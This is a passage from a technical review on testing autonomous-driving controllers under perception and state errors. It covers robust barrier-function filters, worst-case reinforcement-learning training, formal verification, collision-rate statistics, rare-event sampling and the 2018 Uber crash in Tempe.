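Suppose both cars appear to be travelling at 10 m/s, the observed gap is 15.5 metres and κ is 1 per second. If only the position can be wrong, by up to 5.5 metres, the acceleration limit is zero and the ego vehicle can hold its speed. If the other car's speed can also be wrong by up to 5.5 m/s, that car might be travelling at only 4.5 m/s. The limit then becomes −9.2 m/s², which requires harder braking than most cars can manage. To hold its speed with both errors possible, the ego vehicle would need an observed gap of 21 metres.

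Safe-RMM's actual safe region is an ellipse that grows with the ego vehicle's speed. The controller applies the condition to a car directly ahead, a car in the lane it is moving into and a car arriving from a merging lane. This last category presumably includes the crossing cars at the intersection. The ellipse shrinks to nothing when the ego vehicle stops, so a stationary vehicle counts as safe even if another car is about to hit it.

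### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues do not give the value of ε, so it is unclear whether the guarantee covered the test errors, which reached about 5.5 metres and 5.5 m/s. If ε was smaller, the absence of collisions was a good test result that the proof did not guarantee. Safe-RMM's high efficiency scores would be surprising if ε was large enough to cover these errors, because a lane is about 3.5 metres wide and a sideways error of 5.5 metres could make a car in the next lane appear directly in front of the ego vehicle. This suggests a smaller ε, but it is only a guess.

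The written definition also applies the same ε to metres, metres per second and radians, though a heading error of up to 5.5 radians would allow a car to face in any direction. The full optimisation problem lists the ordinary barrier condition instead of the robust one. This may be a slip, since the text describes the controller as robust throughout.

Ahmad and colleagues assume that every vehicle has a bad-data detector that keeps errors within ε, and their guarantee holds only if the detector does so. Their condition covers an attacker who adds a constant bias just small enough to pass the detector. This is an important advantage over the platoon defences described earlier, which might never detect a small constant offset.

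The proof needs several other assumptions:

- **The vehicle moves as the model predicts.** Safe-RMM's model has no tyre slip, so an icy road could invalidate the guarantee.
- **A safe action exists.** If the car ahead hits something and stops dead when the gap is 10 metres, the formula above requires braking at 16.7 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. Zhang and colleagues penalise the policy during training when the controller finds no feasible action, so they evidently expected this to happen.
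- **The ego vehicle observes its own state exactly.** If it misplaces itself by two metres and the other car by 5.5, the gap can be wrong by 7.5 metres.
- **The other vehicle is in the list.** The controller applies one condition per listed vehicle, so a missed detection removes the condition altogether. No value of ε covers that error.

### Training with a worst-case value estimate

The learned policy in Safe-RMM uses a different method, WocaR-RL, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). WocaR-RL trains a second value network to estimate how much reward the policy would earn if an opponent altered its observations by at most ε at every step. It does this without training an opponent, which saves a lot of simulation.

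The method starts by working out which actions an opponent could induce in each state. It uses bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through a network layer by layer and calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. If a car's position could be anywhere from 35 to 41 metres, for example, the result is a range that contains every action the policy could choose. The range may be too wide but never too narrow. The worst-case value *Q* of an action *a* in state *s* then satisfies

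*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × min over *a′* of *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* is any action that a permitted error could induce there. Suppose the ego vehicle is about to reach a junction where waiting is worth 8 and going is worth −50. If the policy would wait despite any permitted error, arriving there is worth 8. If some permitted error would make it go, arriving is worth −50, so the policy learns to approach differently or to become less sensitive to that error.

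Liang and colleagues proved that the exact solution of this equation is the policy's true worst-case value. In practice, a neural network estimates that value from experience, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct. On a simulated walking robot, the method received 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method and used about half as much training data.

Zhang and colleagues say their version needs no prior knowledge of the uncertainties, but it still needs a value of ε to determine which actions an error could induce, and they don't give that value either. In the intersection tests with state errors, Safe-RMM's efficiency score was about 4% higher than that of Safe-MM, which lacks worst-case training. It was already 3% higher without state errors, so most of the gain did not depend on them. There was no consistent gain on the highway, where Zhang and colleagues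 suggest that worst-case training makes the policy avoid low-risk actions.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) describes CARRL, an older method that makes a policy more cautious after training. (Wei and colleagues later gave the same name to an unrelated driving policy.) The method works with a network that estimates the value of each action. At each step, it uses bound propagation to find the lowest value each action could have if the true state were anywhere within ε of the observed one, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. For example, if the value of going straight is between 0.2 and 0.9 and the value of turning is between 0.5 and 0.6, CARRL turns because 0.5 is higher than 0.2.

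Everett and colleagues mainly tested CARRL on a simulated robot that moved at 1 m/s and had to avoid one other moving agent, such as a pedestrian, whose observed position was wrong. They ran 100 trials per setting with each of five random seeds. Without CARRL, collisions increased sharply as the errors grew, whether the errors were random noise or an attack. A larger ε reduced collisions in both cases. Average reward rose until ε was about 0.1, then dropped markedly above about 0.2. With ε at 2.0, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

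Part of the benefit may come from keeping a greater distance. CARRL also reduced collisions with an agent that deliberately steered towards the robot, even though the robot's observations were accurate.

At each step, CARRL calculates a certificate, which is a limit on how much worse its action could be than the best action for the true state. The certificate depends on the network's value estimates being correct. Everett and colleagues note that very cautious actions can take the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where the estimates may be wrong. Liang and colleagues add that certifying each step separately ignores later errors, so an action that looks safe now can lead to a state in which the next error is disastrous.

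For Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε at two standard deviations to cover 95% of errors. For a controller that runs ten times a second, independent errors would exceed that bound about once every two seconds. This setting may be sensible, but it does not guarantee safety over a whole drive.

### Proofs about trained driving networks

Formal verification checks a trained network for a whole range of inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to small networks that steer a simulated car in CARLA directly from camera images. The errors are therefore in the images, not in a list of vehicles. They blended a clear image with a foggy, night-time or low-sun image of the same place, and used bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on how much the steering could change at any blend strength. If the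 average change along the road stayed below a limit, they certified the network for that condition.

Certification agreed with the driving tests in all six informative cases on a highway and in four of six on a second road with tighter corners. Both disagreements involved one network, which was trained on all the conditions. It stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but failed certification for both because, if the fog or darkness varied in strength from place to place in certain ways, the average steering change would exceed the limit.

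The results for a network trained only in clear conditions are harder to explain. Its calculated steering change was 0.69 of the limit at full fog but 1.01 at 41% fog, which Ghalan and colleagues present as a failure hidden between the test conditions. The network did leave the lane on every lap, but those laps were in full fog, where the calculated change was within the limit, so the calculation missed something there too. The reason may be that a car that drifts sideways receives images from positions the calculation did not include.

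In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the verification tool Marabou to check whether a learned parking controller would take specified dangerous actions. It took none of them in three noise-free situations. With noise added to the lidar distances, they checked 1,000 random samples per setting, and in one case 11% produced a dangerous action. At high noise levels, the car often stayed still. Because they checked only samples, these results do not provide a guarantee for a range of errors. They leave verification over ranges of inputs to future work.

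A proof about a whole drive also has to account for how each action affects the next observation. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods often greatly overestimated the range of states a system could reach, so they could fail to certify a safe controller. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the worst case on a fine grid of states. In a test with one obstacle, the region that an established tool marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the region their method marked.

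They also studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading. They proved that it would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stayed within bounds that contained 99.68% of the errors in a test dataset. With bounds that contained 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe, but choosing different values for its two settings made it safe. This is a good use of verification because it identified a specific improvement.

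The grid method is hard to extend to traffic. The rover calculation used 100 values for each of four quantities, or 100 million grid points. Adding one car would add four more quantities, two for position and two for speed, which at the same resolution would multiply the number of grid points by another 100 million.

### How wrong an observation model can be

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) work backwards from an acceptable loss in a policy's value to calculate how inaccurate its observation model can be before the loss exceeds that threshold.

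The observation model gives the probability of each observation in each true state. Here the opponent changes these probabilities by up to δ, whereas in the state-adversarial process described earlier it changes the observation itself. If the model gives a 10% chance of missing a car, a δ of 0.05 allows any chance from 5% to 15%. Increasing δ never improves the worst case, so binary search can find the largest acceptable δ.

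The deviations can be fixed for all steps or can vary with what has happened so far. Varying deviations give an opponent more freedom, so the largest acceptable δ can never be larger than with fixed ones. In an example where a simplified rover has to judge from noisy measurements whether it can cross some sand, the largest acceptable δ for a 10% loss in value was 0.1078 with fixed deviations and 0.1006 with varying ones.

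A fixed deviation does not imply persistent errors, because misses can be independent even when their rate stays at 15%. With varying deviations, a miss can become more likely after an earlier miss, but its probability must stay within δ of the model's. In the example from the last section, a missing car stayed missing with a probability of 95%. If the model assumed independent misses with a probability of 10%, δ would have to be at least 0.85 to include that behaviour.

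The tolerance depends heavily on the task. For a 25% loss, the largest δ was 0.0149 in a standard problem where an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and 0.7063 in one where a rover looks for valuable rocks. The tolerance also depends on the policy. In a factory example, Kraske and colleagues compared policies designed for inspection machines with 99% and 90% accuracy. Both policies initially accepted about one faulty part in 100, but the one designed for the 90% accurate machine tolerated much more additional inaccuracy.

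None of the examples involves driving, and the policies are small decision diagrams instead of neural networks. Unlike the barrier condition, the method can include missed detections, but only if they have nonzero probability in the original model, because an observation with zero probability stays at zero for any δ.

### What a large bound costs

A designer could set ε high enough to cover almost any position or speed error, but the vehicle would then drive as if the worst one were always present. The table extends the following example, and adds a junction that the ego vehicle needs three seconds to clear while another car approaches at an observed 10 m/s:

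| Errors covered | Observed gap needed to hold 10 m/s | Cars per hour in one lane | Distance at which the crossing car must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 2,480 | 30 m |
| 5.5 m in position | 15.5 m | 1,800 | 35.5 m |
| 5.5 m in position and 5.5 m/s in speed | 21 m | 1,410 | 52 m |

The lane figures assume that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps this gap. The larger margins apply even when every observation is accurate. In busy traffic, a 52-metre gap might not appear for a long time.

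If the error bound ε is too large, there may be no suitable action, and Lin and colleagues point out that a barrier function that allows for measurement errors may not exist. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a version that keeps the original guarantee for small errors but guarantees only a larger, less strict set of states once errors pass a threshold. Stronger settings extend the guarantee but can make the controls fluctuate wildly in response to tiny changes in the estimate.

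Ahmad and colleagues make the ego vehicle less cautious around vehicles that have behaved consistently. Every vehicle starts with a trust score of zero and gains trust by passing checks, such as whether its reported movement is physically possible. This seems reasonable for detecting dishonest vehicles, but a sensor can fail despite a good record.

### Whether the policy or the filter passed the test

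When a learned policy and a safety filter pass a test together, the result doesn't show how well the policy handles state errors. The policy might have chosen well, or the filter might have corrected it at every step. In the Safe-RMM tests, the lower-level controller was mostly responsible for safety.

The learned policy can also affect safety by keeping the vehicle out of situations in which the controller has no safe action left, and Safe-RMM's training penalises those situations. The rule-based baseline, RULE, also had a robust controller, but it had one to three collisions in each set of 50 intersection episodes, including two when there were no state errors. The lack of a learned policy may explain these collisions, but so may differences between RULE's controller and Safe-RMM's.

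The filter can also make the policy less efficient. Zhang and colleagues report that a barrier filter with a simple PID controller reduced efficiency by 54% at the intersection and 23% on the highway, compared with the same kind of controller without a filter. Safe-RMM and Safe-MM were safer and much more efficient, so the loss depends on how well the lower-level controller carries out the policy's choices.

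A tester could separate the filter's contribution to safety from the policy's by recording how often the filter changes the policy's action and by how much. Running the same filter with a policy that picks manoeuvres at random would show how much safety the filter provides alone. If the random policy also had no collisions, the learned policy's collision-free result would not be evidence that it can handle state errors. Separating the contributions matters most for missed detections, because the filter has no condition for a car missing from the list, so avoiding that car depends on the policy alone.

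## What a collision count can show

Most of the tests described so far measure safety by counting collisions. Counts are easy to compare, but they often come from few episodes, and a controller can keep its count low by driving very little.

### Five measures, and how a stopped car scores

An ego vehicle that never moves does well on four of the five measures that testers commonly report:

| Measure | Definition | Typical result for a vehicle that never moves |
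|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of episodes with at least one collision | Zero, unless another vehicle hits it |
| Minimum time to collision | Lowest value during an episode of the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed | No finite value, because it never closes in on another vehicle |
| Minimum distance | Smallest gap to any other vehicle during an episode | Large, if it stands clear of traffic |
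| At-fault collision rate | Share of episodes with a collision that the ego vehicle caused | Zero |
| Efficiency | Progress, average speed or a reward based on them | Lowest possible |

*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) defines the collision rate this way, while other studies count collisions per mile. A rate per episode depends on how long the episodes are. Collisions in 2% of 30-second episodes are much more frequent per minute of driving than collisions in 2% of five-minute episodes.

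The Safe-RMM tests include a case in which a controller achieved safety by making less progress. The baseline MCP, which had a safety filter, had 7 collisions in 200 intersection episodes, and the rule-based baseline had 8. But Zhang and colleagues report average efficiency scores of 65 for MCP and 113 for the rule-based controller.

Some benchmarks combine safety and progress in one score, which can reward stopping. *SimLingo* (2025) describes the older scoring formula of the CARLA leaderboard, a public benchmark that scores driving systems on set routes. That formula multiplies the percentage of the route completed by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. A controller that hits a vehicle every 2 km on a 10 km route scores 100 × 0.6⁵, or 7.8, if it finishes. If it stops for good after 4 km, it scores 40 × 0.6², or 14.4.

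*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) pointed out this incentive, and *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that a revised leaderboard now favours completing the route. The new formula, given in *Safety2Drive* (2025), divides the percentage of the route completed by 1 plus 0.7 times the number of vehicle collisions. With this formula, the same controller would score 22.2 for finishing and 16.7 for stopping.

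Too much caution can also cause crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that a vehicle that brakes harder or earlier than other drivers expect may be hit from behind. They therefore grade how cautiously a vehicle drives as well as whether it crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they applied this assessment to Autoware in simulation. Autoware had no collisions in 36 cases where another car cut in, but overreacted in 81% of them. However, it hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

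### Near misses and blame

Minimum distance and time to collision have a statistical advantage over a collision count because every episode contributes a measurement, not only the few that end in a crash. But both can misrepresent how dangerous a situation is. Time to collision is infinite when a car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, and minimum distance can be one metre when a car passes safely in the next lane.

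Errors can also rank differently on these measures than on collision rate. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights, about half of them with perception errors. Without errors, the average minimum distance was 8.62 metres. Missed detections made the odds of a collision 5.2 times as high and reduced the average minimum distance by 1.42 metres. A position error they call linear drift reduced it by slightly more, 1.52 metres, but had no statistically significant effect on collisions.

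When the false or missing car was third in the line of crossing traffic, the odds of a collision fell by about three-quarters, but the average minimum distance also fell, by 1.43 metres, which would normally suggest more danger. Collisions depend on the few closest encounters, which an average can hide. The share of episodes with a minimum distance below one metre would be a better warning sign.

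The average distance fell by between 0.95 and 1.89 metres in all 17 error settings, including those with small errors that left collisions almost unchanged. Such a uniform drop could mean that something besides the errors differed between the two sets of runs, though this is a guess.

To judge who caused a collision, a tester can calculate how hard the ego vehicle would have had to brake to avoid it. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* applies this method to a commercial truck planner. The 300 runs with position errors from a diffusion model produced nine collisions, and in ten other runs the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Avoiding four of the collisions would have required braking at more than 7 m/s², which the truck could not manage, so the researchers classed them as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner.

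The classification is useful but somewhat favors the planner. If a truck keeps closing in on a car, the braking needed to avoid a collision rises without limit just before impact, even if gentle braking would have been enough a few seconds earlier. On average, the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before the collision. By then the truck could not have stopped in time, but an earlier response might have prevented the crash.

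When a controller crashes in a test with a state error, two more runs can help identify the cause. The first repeats the scenario without the error to check whether the crash depended on it. The second keeps the error but uses a different, well-tested controller to check whether another policy could have avoided the crash. If that controller also crashes, the error may have been too large for any policy, although two failures do not prove this.

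### Confidence limits for small counts

Safe-RMM had no collisions in 50 episodes in each condition. To find the highest collision rate *p* that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence, we solve

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05

which gives 5.8%. A controller that crashes in 5.8% of episodes would still get through 50 of them without a collision one time in 20. For larger numbers of episodes, the limit is close to three divided by the number:

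| Episodes, all without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Safe-RMM had no collisions in 400 episodes, so its average collision rate over all eight combinations of scene and error condition was probably below 0.75%. The upper limit for any single combination is still 5.8%.

The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent and differ in ways that affect the driving. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct. Another 48 differed only in objects irrelevant to the ego vehicle's driving, so they added almost no information.

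Comparing two counts requires even more episodes. In the intersection scene, MP, the policy without a safety filter, had collisions in 33 of 50 episodes without state errors and 41 of 50 with random errors. If the errors had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise in 7 to 11% of such experiments, depending on the statistical test, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −1 to +33 percentage points, so the errors may have had no effect or made MP much worse.

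The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. If random errors really did raise the collision rate from 66% to 82%, a test with 50 episodes per condition would detect the change less than half the time. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. This takes roughly the following numbers:

| True collision rates | Episodes needed per condition |
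|---|---|
| 66% and 82% | 120 |
| 66% and 76% | 320 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

Low collision rates are the hardest to compare because most episodes contain no collision. If the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, that would be a serious loss of safety, but 50 episodes per condition would typically contain one collision or none at either rate.

*RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences smaller than 10 percentage points. That seems too few, because with 100 episodes a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 14 points.

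Running more episodes makes the result more precise only for the policy tested. Training again with the same method can produce a noticeably better or worse policy, so a claim about the method requires several training runs.

### Running the same scenarios with and without errors

A tester can reduce the number of episodes needed by running each scenario twice, once with the state error and once without. The tester then counts only the scenarios in which the error caused or prevented a crash.

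If an error raises the collision rate from 1% to 2% and never prevents a crash, a tester who runs each scenario with and without the error needs about 800 pairs, or 1,600 runs, for 80% power. Using two separate sets of scenarios would take 4,600 runs. If the error also prevents a crash in 0.2% of scenarios, the same increase takes about 1,100 pairs to detect. For the change from 66% to 76%, 80 pairs are enough if the error only causes crashes, and about 155 are enough if it causes them in 15% of scenarios and prevents them in 5%.

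The collision totals alone are not enough to judge whether MP's rise from 33 to 41 collisions was due to chance. If both conditions had used the same 50 scenarios, random errors might have caused eight crashes and prevented none. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven only 0.8% of the time. But the errors might instead have caused 17 crashes and prevented nine, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 17% of the time.

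Pairing works only if the simulator produces the same run when given the same inputs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that vehicles and pedestrians in repeated CARLA runs could deviate by up to 59 centimetres from their average path. The deviation stayed within one centimetre only when the computer's load was at most 75% and the run ended at the first collision. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA's pedestrians move randomly even when the tester fixes the seed, the number meant to make random events repeatable. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), parallel computation is one cause of such variation.

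Running the error-free scenarios twice shows how often outcomes change without any state error. If 3% of these scenarios change from safe to crash or from crash to safe, a similar share of changes in the main comparison is not evidence that state errors affect the outcome.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. In one example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping system failed on the same road in two simulators and passed in a third.

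### From a test rate to risk on the road

A collision rate from a test is a rate for the situations and errors that the tester chose. To convert it into a risk on the road, we need to know how often each of them occurs:

crashes per km = sum over all situations *i* and errors *j* of *f*ᵢ × *q*ᵢⱼ × *c*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is how often the vehicle meets situation *i* per kilometre, *q*ᵢⱼ is the share of those encounters in which error *j* occurs, and *c*ᵢⱼ is the collision rate in the test. One value of *j* stands for no error. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar sum over situations, without the separate term for errors. Most tests of state errors provide only *c*ᵢⱼ.

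In the following example, all the figures are invented. A controller never crashes without state errors, and a certain persistent error affects the car that matters in one of every 100,000 encounters:

| Situation | Encounters per million km | Encounters with the error | Collision rate in the test | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | 500,000 | 5 | 20% | 1.0 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 20,000 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.12 |

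A tester who ran the hard-braking and junction situations equally often, always with the error, would report a collision rate of 40% and might conclude that hard braking is the greater danger. On the road, eight times as many crashes would happen at junctions as during hard braking. If the error were 100 times as common, crashes would rise from 1.12 to 112 per million kilometres, but the tester would still report 40%.

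The error frequency also has to be specific to the situation being tested. A parked van near a junction can hide crossing traffic, so errors may be most common where they do the most harm. Multiplying by an average error frequency would then underestimate the risk.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* shows how much a crash rate can depend on the situation. The researchers simulated a car with random observation errors at a four-way intersection and measured its crash rate directly over three weeks on a computer cluster. When the other car came from the south, 707 million runs produced 1,028 crashes, or 1.45 per million. When it came from the north, the rate was 757 per million. An overall rate could therefore fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on the traffic. The researchers chose error sizes that made crashes reasonably frequent, which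 is sensible for testing a search method but means that none of the rates is an estimate for a real car.

The same reasoning applies to fixing faults. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Correcting the behavior that led to a crash found by a search may likewise do little for a controller's safety on the road if the state errors that caused it almost never happen.

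Simulated and real rates can also differ. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing them statistically. Their made-up example has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones. These samples are too small to establish, at 95% confidence, that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other. The problem is worse for collisions, because a small sample of real driving will usually contain none.

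### Estimating failures that are too rare to observe

A tester who knows how often errors occur could draw them at their natural rate and count crashes, but this takes too long for a system that rarely crashes. Measuring a crash probability of one in a million to within about 1% would require ten billion runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous errors more common in testing, then corrects the crash estimate for the change. Suppose a detector misses a car in 1% of frames, independently, and three misses in a row cause a crash. The true probability of a crash in a three-frame run is 0.01³, or one in a million. If the tester raises the miss rate to 50%, one run in eight ends in a crash. The tester then weights each crash by its true probability divided by its probability in the test, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million. One-eighth of eight in a million is one in a million, the true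 probability, and a few dozen runs are enough to get close to it.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied this method to emergency braking in CARLA. The ego vehicle follows another car, starting 15 metres behind it at 70 km/h, and brakes when it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. The car ahead stops abruptly at the end of the road. A perception error model, fitted to a camera detector's results on real images, gives the chance of detecting the car in each frame.

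They compared three ways of sampling:

| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural miss rate | 0 in 10,000 runs | 0 |
| Fixed 50% miss rate | 77 in 100 runs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Fixed 50% miss rate | 748 in 1,000 runs | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned miss rate | 52 in 100 runs | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed 50% miss rate produces many crashes but a useless estimate. The detector also misses the car while it is still far away, when a miss does no harm, so nearly every simulated crash contains dozens of unnecessary misses and has a very small weight. The estimate then depends on the few runs with the fewest such misses. It rose about 18,000-fold when the number of runs increased from 100 to 1,000. A large standard error is the usual sign of an unreliable estimate, but the standard error for 100 runs was only 18% of the estimate.

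The learned method keeps the miss rate near its natural level while the car is far away and raises it only as the car gets close. It ran ten rounds of 100 simulations, and after each round it trained a small network to imitate the runs that came closest to a crash, with some allowance for how likely those runs were. Even so, the standard error was about three-quarters of the estimate.

An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ means one crash in 200 trillion such encounters, which is not believable for a real car. The error model draws each detection separately, given the car's distance and a few other visible properties. If misses tend to persist from one frame to the next, as in the earlier example of 14 missed frames, such a crash could be vastly more likely. Importance sampling accurately calculates the crash probability under a given error model, but it can't correct a model that leaves out this persistence.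 Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their method assumes a well-calibrated model.

More recent work has extended rare-failure estimation to whole traffic systems. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware in a simulation where other drivers behave naturally most of the time but make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then weighted the results to correct for the added danger. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), based its estimate on only about 3,500 episodes.

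This estimate comes closer to a road risk than the collision rates in earlier sections, because the situations occur at roughly realistic frequencies. The simulated human drivers crash partly because they sometimes overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which amounts to a missed detection. Liu and colleagues adjusted the frequency of these lapses until the crashes resembled real ones, so the close match between the simulated and real human crash rates is partly by design. They made no such adjustment for Autoware and assumed that the vehicle's own systems work correctly, so the estimate does not include state errors at realistic frequencies. A natural next step would be to add a perception error model for the ego vehicle.

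Another approach, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If one run in ten comes within five metres of another car, one in ten of those comes within two metres, and so on for six stages, the probability of the final stage is one in a million. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that consulted people in the industry, found that they already use similar techniques but struggle when a scenario has many variables. A sequence of state errors has at least one variable per time step, so the same difficulty applies to the tests discussed here.

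A search that finds many crashes does not provide an estimate of the collision rate unless it weights the crashes by how likely they are. The truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on its collision rate under that error model. But an adversarial search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs.

### When errors appear to have no effect

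A test may find no effect because the controller is robust, because there were too few episodes, or because the errors never influenced what the vehicle did. *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, a poster by He and Mori (2024), probably describes an example of the third. Their controller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in the racing simulator TORCS. When the car was turning and off-centre, they added errors of 0.1 or 0.3 to its position and angle readings, in the direction most likely to cause a crash. These attacks had a success rate close to zero.

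He and Mori attribute this mainly to the steering, which had only five settings: −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. If an error changed the ideal steering value from 0.13 to 0.17, a controller with continuous steering would turn slightly more, but one that picks the nearest of the five settings would choose 0.1 both times. Coarse steering can also increase an error's effect. If the ideal value went from 0.28 to 0.32, the setting would jump from 0.1 to 0.5.

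A second experiment supports He and Mori's explanation. When they changed the chosen steering setting to a neighbouring one, about 60% of attacks succeeded with one trigger condition and 78% with another. The car was therefore quite sensitive to wrong steering, and the sensor errors seem to have had little effect on the steering. But they did not test a controller with finer steering, and they do not state how many runs the sensor test included. They could have checked their explanation directly by recording how often the errors changed the steering, because if the errors never did, the test was in effect a test without errors.

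The study by Nascimento and colleagues found a different kind of null result for linear drift. The odds of a collision were 1.46 times as high as without errors, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 2.74, so linear drift might have reduced the odds by about a third or almost tripled them. The study included more than 18,000 runs in total, but its data on linear drift were too imprecise to show whether the error was dangerous.

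### What a test report should state

For a reader to interpret a collision count, the report needs to include:

- The size of the errors in metres and metres per second, how long each lasts, which vehicles it affects, and whether vehicles can go missing.
- Results for the same controller in the same scenarios without errors.
- The number and length of episodes in each condition, with the collision counts and their confidence limits. For paired runs, it should give the number of crashes that the errors caused and the number they prevented.
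- How many times the researchers trained the policy, and how they chose the version they tested.
- What counts as a collision, how the researchers assigned blame, and what happens to an episode in which the vehicle stops or runs out of time.
- Efficiency, including the share of episodes in which the vehicle reached its destination.
- How often the errors changed the policy's action, and how often a safety filter changed it again.
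- The simulator, its version and the random seeds, along with how much the results vary when nothing changes.
- How often the scenarios and errors occur in real driving, or a plain statement that nobody has measured this. Without these frequencies, the collision rate can help to compare controllers within the test, but it is not an estimate of risk on the road.

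## How simulated errors compare with real sensor failures

Knowing how often an error occurs on the road is useful only if the simulated error resembles the real one. We can check this roughly by asking, for each failure described in official crash reports, whether a tester could have reproduced it by adding a limited error to another road user's position or speed.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Piazzoni and colleagues compared this accident with their simulation, in which the software kept losing track of a pedestrian. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the vehicle was travelling at about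 71 km/h when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The vehicle was then about 110 metres from her, and it could have stopped in 28 metres at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s².

The software recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
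| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the past positions and then usually treated the object as stationary. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore took more than four seconds after detecting her to predict a collision.

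By then, avoiding her would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². In such cases the software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Braking at that limit from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes need to reach full force. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

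A simulated state error could have reproduced part of this failure. The vehicle reported no sensor fault, and the software seems to have located the woman roughly correctly. The main error was in her speed across the road. People walk at about 1.4 m/s, but for most of four seconds the software predicted that she was not moving across the road at all. A persistent error of −1.4 m/s is small compared with the errors of up to about 5.5 m/s in the Safe-RMM tests.

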